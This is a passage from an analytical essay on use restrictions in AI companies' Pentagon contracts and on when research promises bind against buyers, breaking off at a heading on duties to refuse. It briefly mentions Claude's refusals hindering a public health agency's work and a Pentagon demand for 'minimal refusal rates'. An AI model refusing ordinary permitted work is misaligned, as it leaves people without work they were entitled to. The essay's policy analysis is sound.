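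The February wording on surveillance was loose because it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and almost any surveillance programme has some constraint. After public criticism, the two sides added a sentence on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also recorded the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This is a gain, because an agency can buy location records that it might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" don't protect Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. The new sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it permits whatever those laws permit.

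At the same time, Altman announced that the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" this, but the assurance does not appear in the new contract language that the company quotes. The exclusion may follow from the scope of the deal, since OpenAI adds that serving those agencies would require a new agreement.

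OpenAI's public summaries describe stricter limits than its contract clauses set. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the company said in July that its contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause does not rule out that use where no rule requires human control. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) concludes that the wording allows anything the government deems legal. That is a fair reading of the weapons clause, but it slightly overstates what the surveillance clause, as revised in March, allows.

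Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the leaked wording of Google's agreement. Google confirmed only that it had amended an existing contract. In the leaked text, the two sides agree that the system is "not intended" for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that it "should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" expresses an expectation and probably creates no duty. The condition at the end weakens the sentence further. If it applies to both uses, as it can, the clause permits mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight.

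Google's wording covers more than OpenAI's on one point, since it expressly includes target selection, but Google could do little to enforce it. According to the same Reuters report, carried by WDEZ, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to adjust its filters on request. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who publicly criticised the terms, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026). His view that the limits have no legal force fits the leaked sentences, although a clause that hasn't leaked could contradict it.

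### The document that asked for "minimal refusal rates"

One disputed document shows why it matters which version of a contract someone is reading. The papers that the government released to The Intercept include an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003. Its list of what OpenAI had to deliver includes "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version P00003.

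OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the language in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says that The Intercept received a draft. But the outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft.

The Justice Department attorney on the case gave The Intercept conflicting answers about whether the document was the final agreement. The attorney first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time. Days later, the attorney wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one without giving a date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing", offered to find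 out what had happened and then stopped replying.

Both sides' accounts suggest that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but they conflict with the released papers on whether OpenAI signed. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would be true even if OpenAI had signed it on 6 February and a later version had replaced it. In that case, OpenAI's claim that it never agreed would be false. The final P00003 would settle the question, but the 27 February contract won't because the government blacked out all the text under the same heading.

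The phrase is vague. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks it probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer pointless refusals, such as those that hindered the public health agency's use of Claude. The released text gives no target refusal rate and no list of requests the model should answer, so neither reading is certain. A seller could accept the harmless version by listing the kinds of requests the model should stop refusing. Without a list, the buyer can treat any inconvenient refusal as a failure to deliver.

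### Eight questions to ask of a clause

These contracts suggest a test that a researcher can apply to almost any use restriction.

1. **Is the verb binding?** "Shall not" and "will not" create a duty, while "should not" and "is not intended for" usually don't. A binding verb can still carry a condition that empties it, as in OpenAI's weapons clause, so the reader should go on to the end of the sentence.
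2. **Who interprets it?** Somebody has to decide whether searching a million people's purchases for signs of dissent is "mass surveillance". If only the buyer's lawyers decide, the clause means what they think it means. A definition in the contract helps, and so does a named outsider who settles disagreements.
3. **Is the law cited fixed, or as later amended?** A limit that refers to current law on a stated date survives a change in that law. A limit that refers to "applicable law" changes along with it, and the buyer may be the body that makes the change.
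4. **Who controls the filters?** A seller that keeps control can refuse to loosen them. A seller that has promised to adjust them on request has agreed in advance to take part in removing its own limit.
5. **Can the seller see the use?** Access to the requests and answers lets it notice a breach. Even then it may miss the purpose, because a request to sort a list of names looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters.
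6. **Is there an audit?** An auditor can examine records afterwards, including orders and reports that never passed through the model, and can protect secrets that the buyer will not show to a supplier.
7. **Can the seller suspend service?** It needs both the legal right and the technical means. An irrevocable licence removes the right. Ordinary federal contracts also usually oblige a company to keep working while it disputes something with the government, so a seller should not assume that it may simply stop.
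8. **What is the remedy?** A seller might be able to end the contract, claim money or ask a court to forbid the use. If the contract and the general law offer none of these, the restriction depends on the buyer's goodwill.

The Pentagon attaches remedies to terms when it wants something from a seller. Its October guidance on unbiased AI gives a contractor 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may ask how the company trained the model and what safeguards it added. The White House memorandum behind the guidance directs agencies to make compliance important enough that a breach could justify ending the contract, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). A seller could ask the buyer to accept similar terms, including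 written notice, a deadline, access to information and termination if the buyer does not correct a breach. None of the three sellers is known to have obtained all of these terms.

| Question | Anthropic's two prohibitions | OpenAI's published terms | Google's leaked terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding verb? | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Doubtful ("should not") |
| Who interprets? | Unknown | Unknown | Google has no veto over lawful operations |
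| Fixed law? | Not needed: the ban names the uses | OpenAI claims so; only one date appears | No sign of it |
| Control of filters? | Little after delivery | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must adjust them on request |
| Sight of the use? | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Probably not |
| Audit? | Unknown | Unknown: oversight section blacked out | Unknown |
| Power to suspend? | No technical means | OpenAI claims a right to terminate for breach | Unknown |
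| Remedy? | Could withhold new versions | Termination, by OpenAI's account | Unknown |

The answers depend on one another, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that breaking a restriction is worth g to the buyer, that the seller would discover the breach with probability p, and that the buyer would then have to pay damages D. A buyer who cares only about money will respect the restriction when

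pD > g

If a breach is worth 1 million dollars to the buyer and the seller would discover one breach in twenty, the damages must exceed 20 million to deter it. If the seller can never discover a breach, no sum is large enough. Real buyers also care about their reputation and about obeying the law, and an official does not pay damages personally, so this calculation fits a company better than a ministry. But in both cases, a severe remedy has little effect when nobody can detect a breach.

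### Why an isolated network defeats half the test

A classified network has no connection to the public internet. If the buyer runs the model on its own machines inside such a network, no request reaches the seller's servers. The filter may still work, but the buyer decides whether to keep it on and whether to install a newer one.

So the seller can no longer see how its AI is used or suspend that use. It can audit only if the buyer clears an auditor and hands over the records. Its remedies are also weaker, because it can't prove a breach it can't learn about. An employee with a security clearance who saw a breach might be unable to describe it to her own managers, let alone to a newspaper. A binding verb and a fixed legal standard still help, because officials who want to follow the contract will read them, but the seller can't check whether the contract is being followed.

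Jacob Krell, a security specialist at the consultancy Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that the guardrails in Google's agreement were "public relations language, not operational controls". Krell is not a party to the contract, but nothing in the leaked terms contradicts him.

OpenAI's cloud-only service avoids part of this problem. The company says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits, and it has engineers and safety researchers with clearances. This is the best technical answer from any of the three companies. But it still depends on the Pentagon, which grants the clearances and can withdraw them, and the public cannot tell how much those researchers see.

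A seller with no off switch keeps some influence through updates. Hegseth wants the newest models running within 30 days of their public release and considers months-old models inadequate, so a company that stops sending new versions withholds something the Pentagon values. He had foreseen that kind of dependence, since the same memorandum orders officials to build systems whose components they can replace quickly. A seller's influence will shrink as replacement becomes easier, but *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

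### The government's reply

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, regards a supplier's power to stop the service as a danger to soldiers. According to Mint, his talks with Anthropic covered Golden Dome (Trump's planned missile shield), Chinese hypersonic missiles and drone swarms. In such cases a commander may have only minutes to act, and a filter that blocks the wrong request could get people killed. Michael wanted a steady partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

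That is a strong argument against letting a company cut off service without warning, because no commander should have to wonder whether a company's lawyer will end a defence halfway through. It is a much weaker argument against the rest of the test, since a clear definition, an audit after the event and a right not to renew the contract do not halt an operation. Anthropic could not switch Claude off on the Pentagon's network, so the danger there could come only from a limit built into the model or a future update.

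Michael also argues that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in private hands (quoted in Toh and Mullins). Some critics of military AI agree with him. Khlaaf told The Intercept it worried her that companies were deciding matters of war, including the guardrails, that are "ultimately state obligations". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". A limit that protects a whole population should not depend on which supplier won a tender or how badly it needed the money.

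These objections are good reasons to legislate, but they don't mean a company must sell without limits until a law passes. As the University of Oxford comment points out, the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic or invited new bids instead of imposing the designation that Anthropic is still fighting in court. Either course would have left military policy with the government and the company free to decline.

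The government's position is also weaker on surveillance than on weapons. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. If so, an explicit ban would not prevent any lawful operation. The Pentagon might still object to letting a supplier judge whether it had obeyed the law, but an independent auditor could do that instead, without giving the supplier a veto.

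### The speech-model offer

The security firm that wants the three researchers' speech model has offered a contract that fails on every question. It contains no restriction, so there is no verb to examine and nothing to interpret. "Lawful" would mean whatever the law permits at the time, possibly in whichever country the firm runs the model. Once the firm had the weights, the researchers would have no filter to control, no records to audit and no service to suspend. Identifying speakers would break no term, so the researchers would have no claim against the firm under the contract.

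Suppose the researchers object and the firm returns with a new draft, which says the model "is not intended for" identifying speakers "without appropriate authorisation". The verb is weak, the firm can authorise itself, and the answers to the other questions are as bad as before, though the researchers may feel they have won something.

The researchers would do better to change what they sell. They could keep the weights and the filter on their own server, let the firm send in recordings, and return only an estimate of illness. The contract could forbid the firm to identify or try to identify any speaker, define "identify", let an auditor inspect the firm's records, and allow the researchers to suspend the service if they find a breach. This version does well on most of the test, but the firm could still attach an illness estimate to a name it already knows, so the audit has to cover the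 firm's records as well as the server's. A firm that wants to screen people for disease, with their agreement, could accept these terms, presumably at a lower price, but one that wants to recognise voices will probably lose interest.

If the firm insists on having the weights, the researchers can rely only on a written ban, an audit and damages. With the figures above, a breach worth 1 million dollars to the firm and a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, damages would have to exceed 20 million dollars to deter a breach, on a purchase of 3 million. Few firms would sign that, and three researchers could hardly afford to sue for the money. Even a contract that passed all eight questions would bind only the firm and the researchers. The 4,000 volunteers would not be party to it, and they agreed to give their recordings on the terms of the consent form.

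## Which research promises bind against a buyer, and who can release them

The three speech researchers have probably made other promises besides the consent form. A research team can take on a commitment whenever it applies for a grant, borrows data, publishes with colleagues or answers questions at a conference, and it may not file that commitment with its contracts. The team has to find these promises before it can tell whether it is free to sell.

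### Listing the promises by recipient

It helps to sort the list by recipient, because normally only the recipient can release the maker from a promise.

| Recipient | Typical research promise | Where to look | Who can give a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research participants | To use their data for one purpose and not to identify them | Consent forms, information sheets, recruitment adverts | Each participant, for her own data |
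| Data donors, such as a hospital or an archive | Not to resell the data or combine it with other records | Data-use agreements, licences | The donor, for its own conditions only |
| Co-authors | To decide together who gets the code or the weights | Emails, authorship agreements | Every co-author who received the promise |
| Funders | To publish the results or serve a public purpose | Grant terms, and the application itself | The funder |
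| The seller in an acquisition | To keep a restriction after the sale | The sale contract and any letters attached to it | The sellers, in the way the contract lays down |
| The public | Not to work on certain uses | Pledges, published principles, talks, interviews | Nobody in particular |

For each promise on its list, the team should record the exact words, the date, who spoke or signed, and to whom the promise was made. A hospital that supplies old scans can waive its own conditions, but not the promises it made to patients. The list should also include promises to any company that paid for the research. These can conflict with the others, because sponsors sometimes ask researchers not to disclose results that participants ought to hear.

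### Why a promise outlasts a better offer

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on the assurance it gives. Suppose a researcher deliberately leads a volunteer to expect that she will use his recording only to study illness. She knows he wants this assurance, she intends to give it, and both of them understand all of this. She must then do what she promised, unless he consents to something else or she has a special justification. Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject this principle, because people need to be able to rely on one another and it places little burden on the person promising, who was free not to promise.

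He asks less of someone who has only led others to expect something, for example by announcing a plan. That person must take reasonable steps to prevent the losses others would suffer, and an early warning may be enough. After a promise, neither a warning nor compensation is enough, because the recipient wanted assurance that the promised thing would be done.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), object that this reasoning may be circular. The volunteer can only feel sure if he has some reason to think the researcher will keep her word. If his reason is that she has a duty to keep it, then the duty existed before the assurance that was supposed to create it. Another difficulty is that a volunteer may sign without reading, or privately believe that researchers sell everything. He has received no assurance, yet most people would say the researcher owes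 him what she owes the others.

David Owens's account explains this volunteer's case better. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), he argues that a promise gives its recipient authority over what the maker does. People value that authority for its own sake, apart from any information about how the maker will behave, so the promise binds even if the recipient expected nothing from it. But it is hard to see why bare authority should matter so much when breaking the promise would do the recipient no other harm.

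Scanlon and Owens would agree that a buyer cannot release researchers from a promise to a volunteer. On Scanlon's account, the volunteer's consent is what counts because he received the assurance. On Owens's account, a release is a use of the volunteer's authority. A security firm that pays the researchers gives them a motive to break their promise, but it does not obtain the volunteer's consent. The firm could separately offer to pay him for that consent, and he could refuse.

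Some lawyers think a contract leaves each side free to break it and pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a judge on the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1897 that the legal duty to keep a contract means only that whoever breaks it can expect to pay damages. On that view, a rich enough buyer could break a promise, cover the damages and leave everybody better off. This works tolerably well for a late delivery of steel but badly for a voice recording, because nobody knows how much harm the speaker will suffer if strangers can identify her in ten years' time, and she never agreed to put a price on that harm.

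A release also has to meet roughly the standard of the original consent. The recipient must know what the buyer wants to do, be free to refuse, and actually answer, so silence in response to an email does not count as agreement.

### Four excuses

People who break a research promise rarely deny having made it and more often say that circumstances have changed. But circumstances always change between a promise and an offer, and the offer is itself one of the changes, so change alone doesn't excuse breaking the promise. A fair test is whether both sides would have accepted an exception if someone had raised the case at the beginning. The volunteers would presumably have let a researcher identify a speaker whose recording showed signs of a stroke, but they would hardly have agreed to an exception for a high bid. If the researcher can still reach the people to whom she made the promise, she can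 ask them instead of guessing.

**Duress** can come before a promise or after it. A promise extracted by a threat binds very weakly or not at all, but a freely made promise still binds if someone later uses threats to get it broken. Hegseth's threats against Anthropic were of this second kind. A threat to a company's survival can reduce its blame for breaking a promise, but the company still owes a prompt warning, and whatever repair it can manage, to the people it made the promise to, because they did nothing to cause the threat.

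Keeping a promise can become harmful. For example, a team that promised to delete its data may find evidence in it of a dangerous side effect. This can be a good reason to break the promise, and Scanlon allows for it under special justification. Buyers can make the same kind of argument by claiming that a model without limits would save soldiers' lives. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how serious and certain the harm is, and on whether a smaller departure from the promise would prevent it. A team that needs the data for one safety study can keep it for that study and tell the participants, but that need does not justify selling the data.

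The last excuse for breaking a promise is a **duty to an employer**. An employer can take an employee off a project or decide what the company sells, but it can't release her from what she promised to somebody else. If she told it about the promise when it hired her, it has little ground for complaint. If she said nothing and then accepted work that conflicts with the promise, she created the conflict and may owe something to both sides. A buyer can be at fault too. In US and English law, a person who knowingly persuades somebody to break a contract can be liable, although this does not cover purely moral promises.

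### What the law will enforce

The law enforces some research promises quite strictly and ignores others, depending more on what a promise is about than on how solemnly it was made.

Promises about personal data have the most legal support. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Since 2019, consent forms for identifiable data have had to state whether researchers may remove the identifying details and reuse the data without asking participants again. The government can suspend an institution's permission to do such research, which universities take very seriously. But participants generally cannot sue under the rule, and it does not cover a security firm that does no federal research or, for the most part, data that no longer identify anyone.

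The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It gives scientific research some latitude, but selling an identification tool would be hard to present as research. Using health data, or using voice data to identify someone, requires a special justification such as explicit consent, which people can withdraw. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the people affected can claim compensation.

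A buyer may reply that it wants only the model, not the recordings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

US consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, including misleading public statements. In 2000 a bankrupt online toy shop, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share customers' details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, sued. It was at first willing to accept a sale to a similar business that would honour the promise. In the end Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, paid 50,000 dollars to have the list destroyed. The promise therefore held against a buyer even though Toysmart was bankrupt.

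The FTC has applied the same law to models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had built with them. A team that trains a model on data it obtained with a false assurance could lose the model too. The law applies only if the statement matters to consumers' choices. Most non-profit universities fall outside the FTC's powers, and consumers themselves cannot sue under the federal statute.

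American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. They can do so if the person who made the promise should have expected the recipient to act on it, the recipient did act on it, and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. In 1982, reporters at two Minnesota newspapers promised anonymity to a political source, Dan Cohen. Their editors overruled them and printed his name, and he lost his job the same day. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that press freedom did not protect the papers from a promissory estoppel claim, and Minnesota's highest court then upheld an award of 200,000 dollars. The reporters' promise bound the papers even though the editors had promised nothing. English law mostly allows such a promise to be used only as a defence.

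A condition in the sale of a company is an ordinary contract term, so the sellers can enforce it or agree with the buyer to change or drop it. Employees and the public usually have no say unless the contract gives them one. A seller who sues may struggle, because she has to show what she personally lost when the new owner used the technology in a way she disliked.

A pledge, meaning a public promise that a person or organisation signs, usually has no legal force, because nobody pays for it, it seldom concerns personal data, and few consumers choose a product because of it. An employee who took a job because of a pledge could perhaps argue promissory estoppel, but she would need to prove a loss, and the claim would be novel.

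### Two researchers who had promised silence

Medical researchers faced these conflicts long before AI companies did. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was running trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. The manufacturer, Apotex, partly funded the trials, and Olivieri had signed a contract that restricted what she could disclose without the company's consent.

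In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, stopped the trials and warned her of legal action if she spoke. She informed the patients anyway. She later reported that the drug might also damage the liver, and published her findings in 1998.

The hospital and the University of Toronto gave her little effective help. The university was discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her programme, then reinstated her within weeks after foreign experts intervened. Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie (2001) investigated the case for the Canadian Association of University Teachers and found that she had acted properly and that both institutions had failed to support her. Ontario's medical regulator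 also cleared her. Lawsuits between her and Apotex went on for years.

Other researchers disagreed with her about the drug's effect on the liver, and regulators approved it in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. Her case for speaking still holds, because the patients had joined a trial on the understanding that their doctors would tell them about new risks, and they needed the warning while the question was still open. Although Apotex could have released her from her promise of silence, it could not release her from her duty to the patients.

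Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, stayed silent for longer. The maker of Synthroid, a widely used thyroid drug, had paid her to compare it with cheaper versions, under a contract that forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990 she had found that the products were equivalent. Boots, which had bought the maker, attacked the study's methods, although university reviews found only minor flaws.

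*JAMA*, a leading medical journal, accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication, because Boots had threatened to sue and the university's lawyers had told her they would not defend her. Boots then sold its drug business to the German company BASF. The new owner allowed publication only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996 and the US drug regulator intervened. The paper appeared in April 1997, with an estimate that patients could save $356 million a year by switching.

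Dong's trial volunteers were in no danger, so nobody in her case was as clearly entitled to a warning as Olivieri's patients were. The harm fell on the public, who went on paying for the more expensive drug. The recipient of her promise eventually released her, as the theory requires, but did so under outside pressure and more than six years after she had the result. Both women would have been better off if someone had compared the sponsor's contract with their other duties before they signed it.

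### What Google promised DeepMind, and what DeepMind promised everybody else

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, has said the terms of sale specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, the research scientist who opposed Google's Pentagon contract and left in June 2026, repeats those words in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, his article for the news site Transformer.

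Google also had to set up an internal ethics committee. It did so, but had not made the members' names public, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet*. The same article reports that Hassabis assured an audience that he would not allow military use of DeepMind's technology. Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reports that when a listener accused him of selling out to the Americans, he replied that military and intelligence applications were "already ruled out".

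These public answers matter because Hassabis received one promise and made another. Google made its promise to the people who sold DeepMind, including Hassabis. He could release Google for his own part, and he seems to have done so in practice by co-writing the 2025 announcement that dropped Google's ban on weapons work. If the contract gave the other sellers a say, they would have had to agree too, including early investors such as Peter Thiel. Outsiders know the agreement mainly through Hassabis and press reports, so they can't tell whether it had an end date or whether the sellers formally changed it. But no agreement between Google and the sellers could release Hassabis from what he had told the public, or from what he may have told the scientists he hired.

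The second promise was the pledge on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis signed in his own name. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global AI experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence* also lists as signatories DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research.

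The signers promised that they would "neither participate in nor support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The text, which Security Solutions Media reprinted, also called on governments to ban such weapons by law and presented the signers' own restraint as a standard until those laws existed. No treaty banning the weapons was in force when Google signed its classified contract in April 2026, so the pledge had not expired. It set no end date and named nobody to judge a breach. It also did not define "support", and the later dispute depends on what that word means.

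Google's contract calls only for "appropriate human oversight" of autonomous weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Information that this would not necessarily put a human between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported his comment and added that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

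#### Turner's charge and Hassabis's defence

Turner writes that the 2025 change of principles and the contract "appear to violate that pledge". He thinks a signer still at Google can honestly explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that he no longer holds it and why, or quit. He argues that a pledge is supposed to bind when keeping it requires sacrifice, and that if signers stay and say nothing, other people learn to ignore the next pledge. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he also responds to the objection that the contract merely fails to forbid autonomous weapons. He says a company that has given up its ability to see how the military uses its model cannot use ignorance as a defense.

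In April 2025, Billy Perrigo of TIME reminded Hassabis of the 2014 contract, pointed out that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to the US and Israeli militaries, and asked whether he had compromised in order to build advanced AI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered (Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He said Google had changed course because the world had become so much more dangerous that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and because open models had spread so widely that anybody could now use good AI for anything. He saw a moral duty to help where Google had rare skills, such as defence against cyberattacks and biological threats. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

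Two months earlier he had told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them (Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025)). So he had not renounced the substance of the 2018 pledge. Both interviews were more than a year before the classified contract, so they are a better defence against the charge about Google's principles than against the charge about the contract.

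A Google spokesperson came closest to defending the contract itself, saying that the company was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models and was doing no custom work or model development, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. This matters for the pledge because supplying a general tool is further from building a weapon than designing its targeting software is. Most people would not accuse a maker of office computers of supporting every missile that its customers plan. But the comparison is weaker when the buyer has asked for the right to use the tool in weapons and the seller has agreed to adjust the safety filters on request.

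Turner's case is stronger on the sale condition than on the pledge. Classified work for the Pentagon is a military purpose, so the contract conflicts with the 2014 condition as Hassabis described it, and only a release from the sellers could resolve the conflict. The changed circumstances Hassabis cites are real, but they only weakly meet the test for an excuse. A ban on military use matters mainly when a military wants the technology, as it will in a more dangerous world. His duty to help with cyber defence would support a narrow exception, which he could have asked the other sellers to accept, but not a contract for every lawful purpose.

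His claim that nothing had changed is also hard to accept, because a ban rules something out in advance, while weighing its benefits and harms could still lead to allowing it. He may sincerely have thought of the ban as one result of such weighing, but his listeners in the years after the sale could not have known that and understood him to mean a ban.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion about the 2018 pledge. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has put Google's models into an autonomous weapon. Whether Google DeepMind has already broken the pledge depends on whether "support" includes supplying a model to a buyer who may use it that way. If it does, Turner's inference is reasonable. Otherwise, the organisation has so far only given up its means of keeping the pledge, which is still serious because it can no longer tell whether it is keeping it.

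#### What the signers owe

The individual signers made a promise about their own conduct and did not commit to stopping their employer. Turner's view that Dean should have threatened to resign therefore goes further than the pledge's wording, unless building the model is itself a form of support. That reading is plausible for Dean, who was by then Google's chief scientist and co-led the work on its Gemini models, but less plausible for a signer at Google who studies proteins.

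No single person can release any of the signers, because they made their promises to the whole public. Scanlon's account gives a claim to people who wanted the assurance and relied on it, such as colleagues who joined the company or campaigners who put their efforts elsewhere. A signer who has changed his mind can't undo their reliance, but he can warn them before they rely on him further. Turner's first two options, an explanation or an open withdrawal, are therefore close to the minimum that signers owe. Withdrawing openly doesn't turn the earlier promise into just a statement of intent, and people may fairly think less of the signer's next promise.

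Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years. He and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Who is Jeff Dean?* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that they were excited to try something new in a smaller setting. The quoted passages do not mention the Pentagon. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times the new company might make decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests.

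Turner later added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, though he conceded that no public information connects the departure with the contract. Dean's conduct does fit the pledge better now that he no longer builds the model that Google sells to the Pentagon. But Turner's note is generous, because Google has invested in Dean's company and supplies its computing, as The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reported. It is also not public whether the pledge played any part in Dean's decision. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day on the same day, but stayed on as its chairman and as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

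### The 4,000 volunteers

The speech researchers' list might have five entries. They promised 4,000 volunteers to use the recordings only to detect illness and not to let anyone identify the speakers. They also promised a clinic that had recruited some of the volunteers that they would not pass on its patients' data. Their grant application described a tool for doctors. In their published paper, they wrote that they would share the model with medical researchers. Finally, the three agreed to decide jointly who gets the weights.

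The security firm's offer conflicts with most of these promises, but the one to the volunteers matters most. The researchers promised not to identify them and to use their recordings only for detecting illness, and the firm may notice only the first part. Even if the firm never identified any volunteer, a sale "for any lawful purpose" would break the second. The firm might answer that the form covers recordings, while it is buying numbers that a computer has learned from them. Few volunteers would have made that distinction. The researchers asked for the recordings to train a model, so a promise about their use that left out the model would have given the volunteers almost no assurance.

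None of the usual excuses for breaking a promise applies here. Only the price has changed, nobody has threatened the researchers, and keeping the promise harms no one unless the firm can point to a specific danger that its product would prevent. If a university employs the three and orders them to sell, it can overrule their wishes but not the consent form, which its own ethics committee probably approved.

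The researchers can, however, ask the volunteers for a release. They would write to each one, explain who the firm is and what it could do without the filter, and let anyone refuse without giving a reason. They could also offer to share the money. If the researchers kept nothing for themselves, each of the 4,000 volunteers would get 750 dollars of the three million. An ethics committee should review the letter first, because a sum like that might lead people who are short of money to accept a risk they would otherwise avoid.

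Suppose 2,600 volunteers agree, 900 refuse and 500 never reply. Each volunteer who agrees releases the researchers only for her own recording, but the existing model learned from everyone's. The team would have to train a new model on the 2,600 recordings, which would probably be less accurate and might be worth less to the firm. The team would still need consent from the clinic and perhaps the funder, and would have to correct its public statement about medical research.

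Even if all 4,000 agreed, the model would still recognise the voices of people who never took part in the study. The researchers promised those people nothing, so a duty to refuse for their sake would have to rest on something other than a promise.

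## When a researcher is justified in refusing

Selling the speech model could also harm people outside the study, to whom the three researchers have promised nothing. A woman who phones a newspaper about her employer, for example, may lose her job if a security firm can match her voice to a name. Whether such a risk obliges the researchers to refuse depends on how bad the harm would be, what the firm intends and what other sellers would do, so it is harder to settle than whether they must keep a promise.

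### Permission and duty

A researcher may refuse a deal if declining it wrongs nobody. She ought to refuse if accepting would be wrong. Occasionally she ought not to refuse, because people need her help and declining would wrong them. People debating military AI often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another. Google's engineers may have been free to turn down Pentagon work without having a duty to, and the work may help soldiers without any particular engineer being obliged to do it.

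A researcher who has signed nothing may refuse to work for a buyer, even just because the work is dull, and she does not have to explain why. She has less freedom once she has taken a job or signed a contract, but she can usually still leave on the agreed terms.

Researchers can have a duty to supply a model, though this is rare. Suppose an ambulance service wants the speech model, with its filter in place, to recognise strokes in emergency calls. The volunteers agreed to illness detection, supplying the model would be little burden to the researchers, and no other model can do this. If the researchers refused because they disliked the government that runs the ambulances, patients would suffer, and most people would say the researchers ought to have helped.

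A duty to refuse needs the most argument, because it tells a researcher to bear a loss for other people's sake.

### Five conditions for a duty to refuse

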